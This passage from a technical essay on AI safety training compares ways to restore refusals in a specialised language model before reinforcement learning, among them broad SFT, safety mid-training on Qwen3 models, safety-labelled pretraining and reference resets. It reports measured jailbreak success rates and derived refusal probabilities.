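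### Repairing the model before freezing it

Repair raises p in the model that will serve as both the reference and the starting point for training, which lowers both the required reward gap and the number of samples needed.

Developers can mix general text back into the specialist data, or train on general text afterwards. Such replay helps a model keep its general skills, but it probably does little to raise p, because refusals are scarce in web text. Lu and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because their mathematics branch didn't lack refusals to begin with.

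Broad SFT is more direct, because the data can contain the missing refusals. If it raises the specialised model's p from 0.001 to 0.05 and the developers then freeze that model as the reference, the reward gap needed for 99% safety at β = 0.1 falls from 1.15 to 0.75. Like any new data, the SFT examples correct the prompts they cover more reliably than others.

Safety-oriented mid-training adds safety material before SFT. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tested it in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) on Qwen3 base models of three sizes. For each of about 185,000 safety and general prompts, the base model wrote a structured document covering the goal of the request, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. A larger model filtered the results, and the base model trained on about 200 million tokens of the filtered text.

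The table gives the average share of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, that succeeded. The SFT data in the last two columns contained no safety examples.

| Base model | No further training | Safety mid-training | General SFT | Safety mid-training, then general SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

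Safety mid-training roughly halved the success rate of attacks, even after SFT that never mentioned safety. The paper's headline reduction of 70–75% for this setting comes from a weaker comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning for the SFT data. General scores also rose, though some of that gain probably came from base models learning to answer in the expected form.

The benefit also persisted after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B using general prompts, with and without safety prompts mixed in. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary base model and by 1.4 points for the mid-trained one. When every mid-training prompt was unsafe, no attack succeeded, but the model refused far more harmless requests. A mix in which a quarter of the prompts were unsafe gave the best overall result.

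It isn't clear that the mid-training stage itself explains the gains. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning data for SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model, 22.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.5% when they used it for mid-training. But their ordinary SFT on a balanced set of self-written answers resulted in a 10.8% success rate, so the 22.8% may be due more to that particular SFT run than to the stage. Much of the mid-training data was also in chat format, which makes the two stages harder to distinguish.

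Other safety texts had less durable effects. Zhao and colleagues mid-trained the same base models on two earlier corpora, including Tice and colleagues' documents on aligned AI. After balanced SFT, both corpora made the models safer than SFT alone did. After general-only SFT, attacks succeeded more often on these models than on models with no safety mid-training, at every model size. The SFT answers came from different models in these runs, which may explain part of the reversal.

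*Model Spec Midtraining* trains a model on documents derived from a written specification of how the model should behave. These documents influence what the model learns from later fine-tuning, but a few contrary examples can override them, so they seem better suited to guiding safety training than to replacing it.

These experiments used general base models, so they show how much safety mid-training improves an ordinary model. For the three Qwen models, the change in the average rate corresponds to a rise of 1.6 to 2.0 in the log-odds of a safe answer. The specialised model needs a rise of 6.9 just to refuse the password request half the time. Individual prompts can change much more than the average, but the comparison suggests that one modest round of training on safety text may not be enough for the specialised model.

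A more radical option is to intervene during pretraining. Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" after every few sentences of the training text, and trained the model to stop after an "unsafe" verdict. In their artificial world of drugs and outcomes, this cut compliance with prefilled harmful answers from 30.6% to 7.6%, and compliance after further harmless fine-tuning from 43.2% to 2.2%. The method requires pretraining from scratch, so it can't repair a finished model.

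### Comparing the interventions

The table applies each intervention to the specialised model and the password request. Entries without a measured figure follow from the formulas above or are judgements.

| Intervention | Rare safe answers | Skew among equally rewarded answers | Sampling cost | Specialist skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets, k full rounds | Same as β/k | Unchanged at the optimum, but errors accumulate | High until refusals appear | Protection weakens with each reset |
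| DAR | Same as αβ in the limit | Unchanged at the optimum | High until refusals appear | Some protection remains |
| Geometric mix with a general model | p of 0.03 or less | 9:1 becomes 3:1 | High if only the specialised policy samples | Pulled part of the way to the general model |
| Arithmetic mix with a general model | p of 0.25 | Nearly even | Low if the general model also samples | Answers that either model favours stay likely |
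| Anchor from before specialisation | p of 0.5 | Same as the earlier model | High from specialised weights | At risk where the reward ignores it |
| No reference (SimPO, ORPO) | No pull towards scripts, but the weights remain skewed | Depends on the weights and pairs | None if others write the pairs | Unprotected |
| General-text replay | Probably little change | Probably little change | Probably little change | Slightly diluted |
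| Broad SFT with refusals | p rises on covered prompts | Follows the demonstrations | Falls as p rises | Some risk of forgetting |
| Safety mid-training | Attack success fell 72% to 81% in general models | Unmeasured | Falls as p rises | Untested, though general scores rose |

If only the reference policy changes, the specialised model must still sample the first refusals itself, unless another model supplies them. Repair and resets therefore work better together than either does alone. Broad SFT that raises the refusal probability p to 0.05 makes refusals common enough to sample. If that checkpoint is the reference, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.46, the optimal policy responds safely 84% of the time after one round. Resetting the reference to that policy and running a second round raises this to 99.8%.
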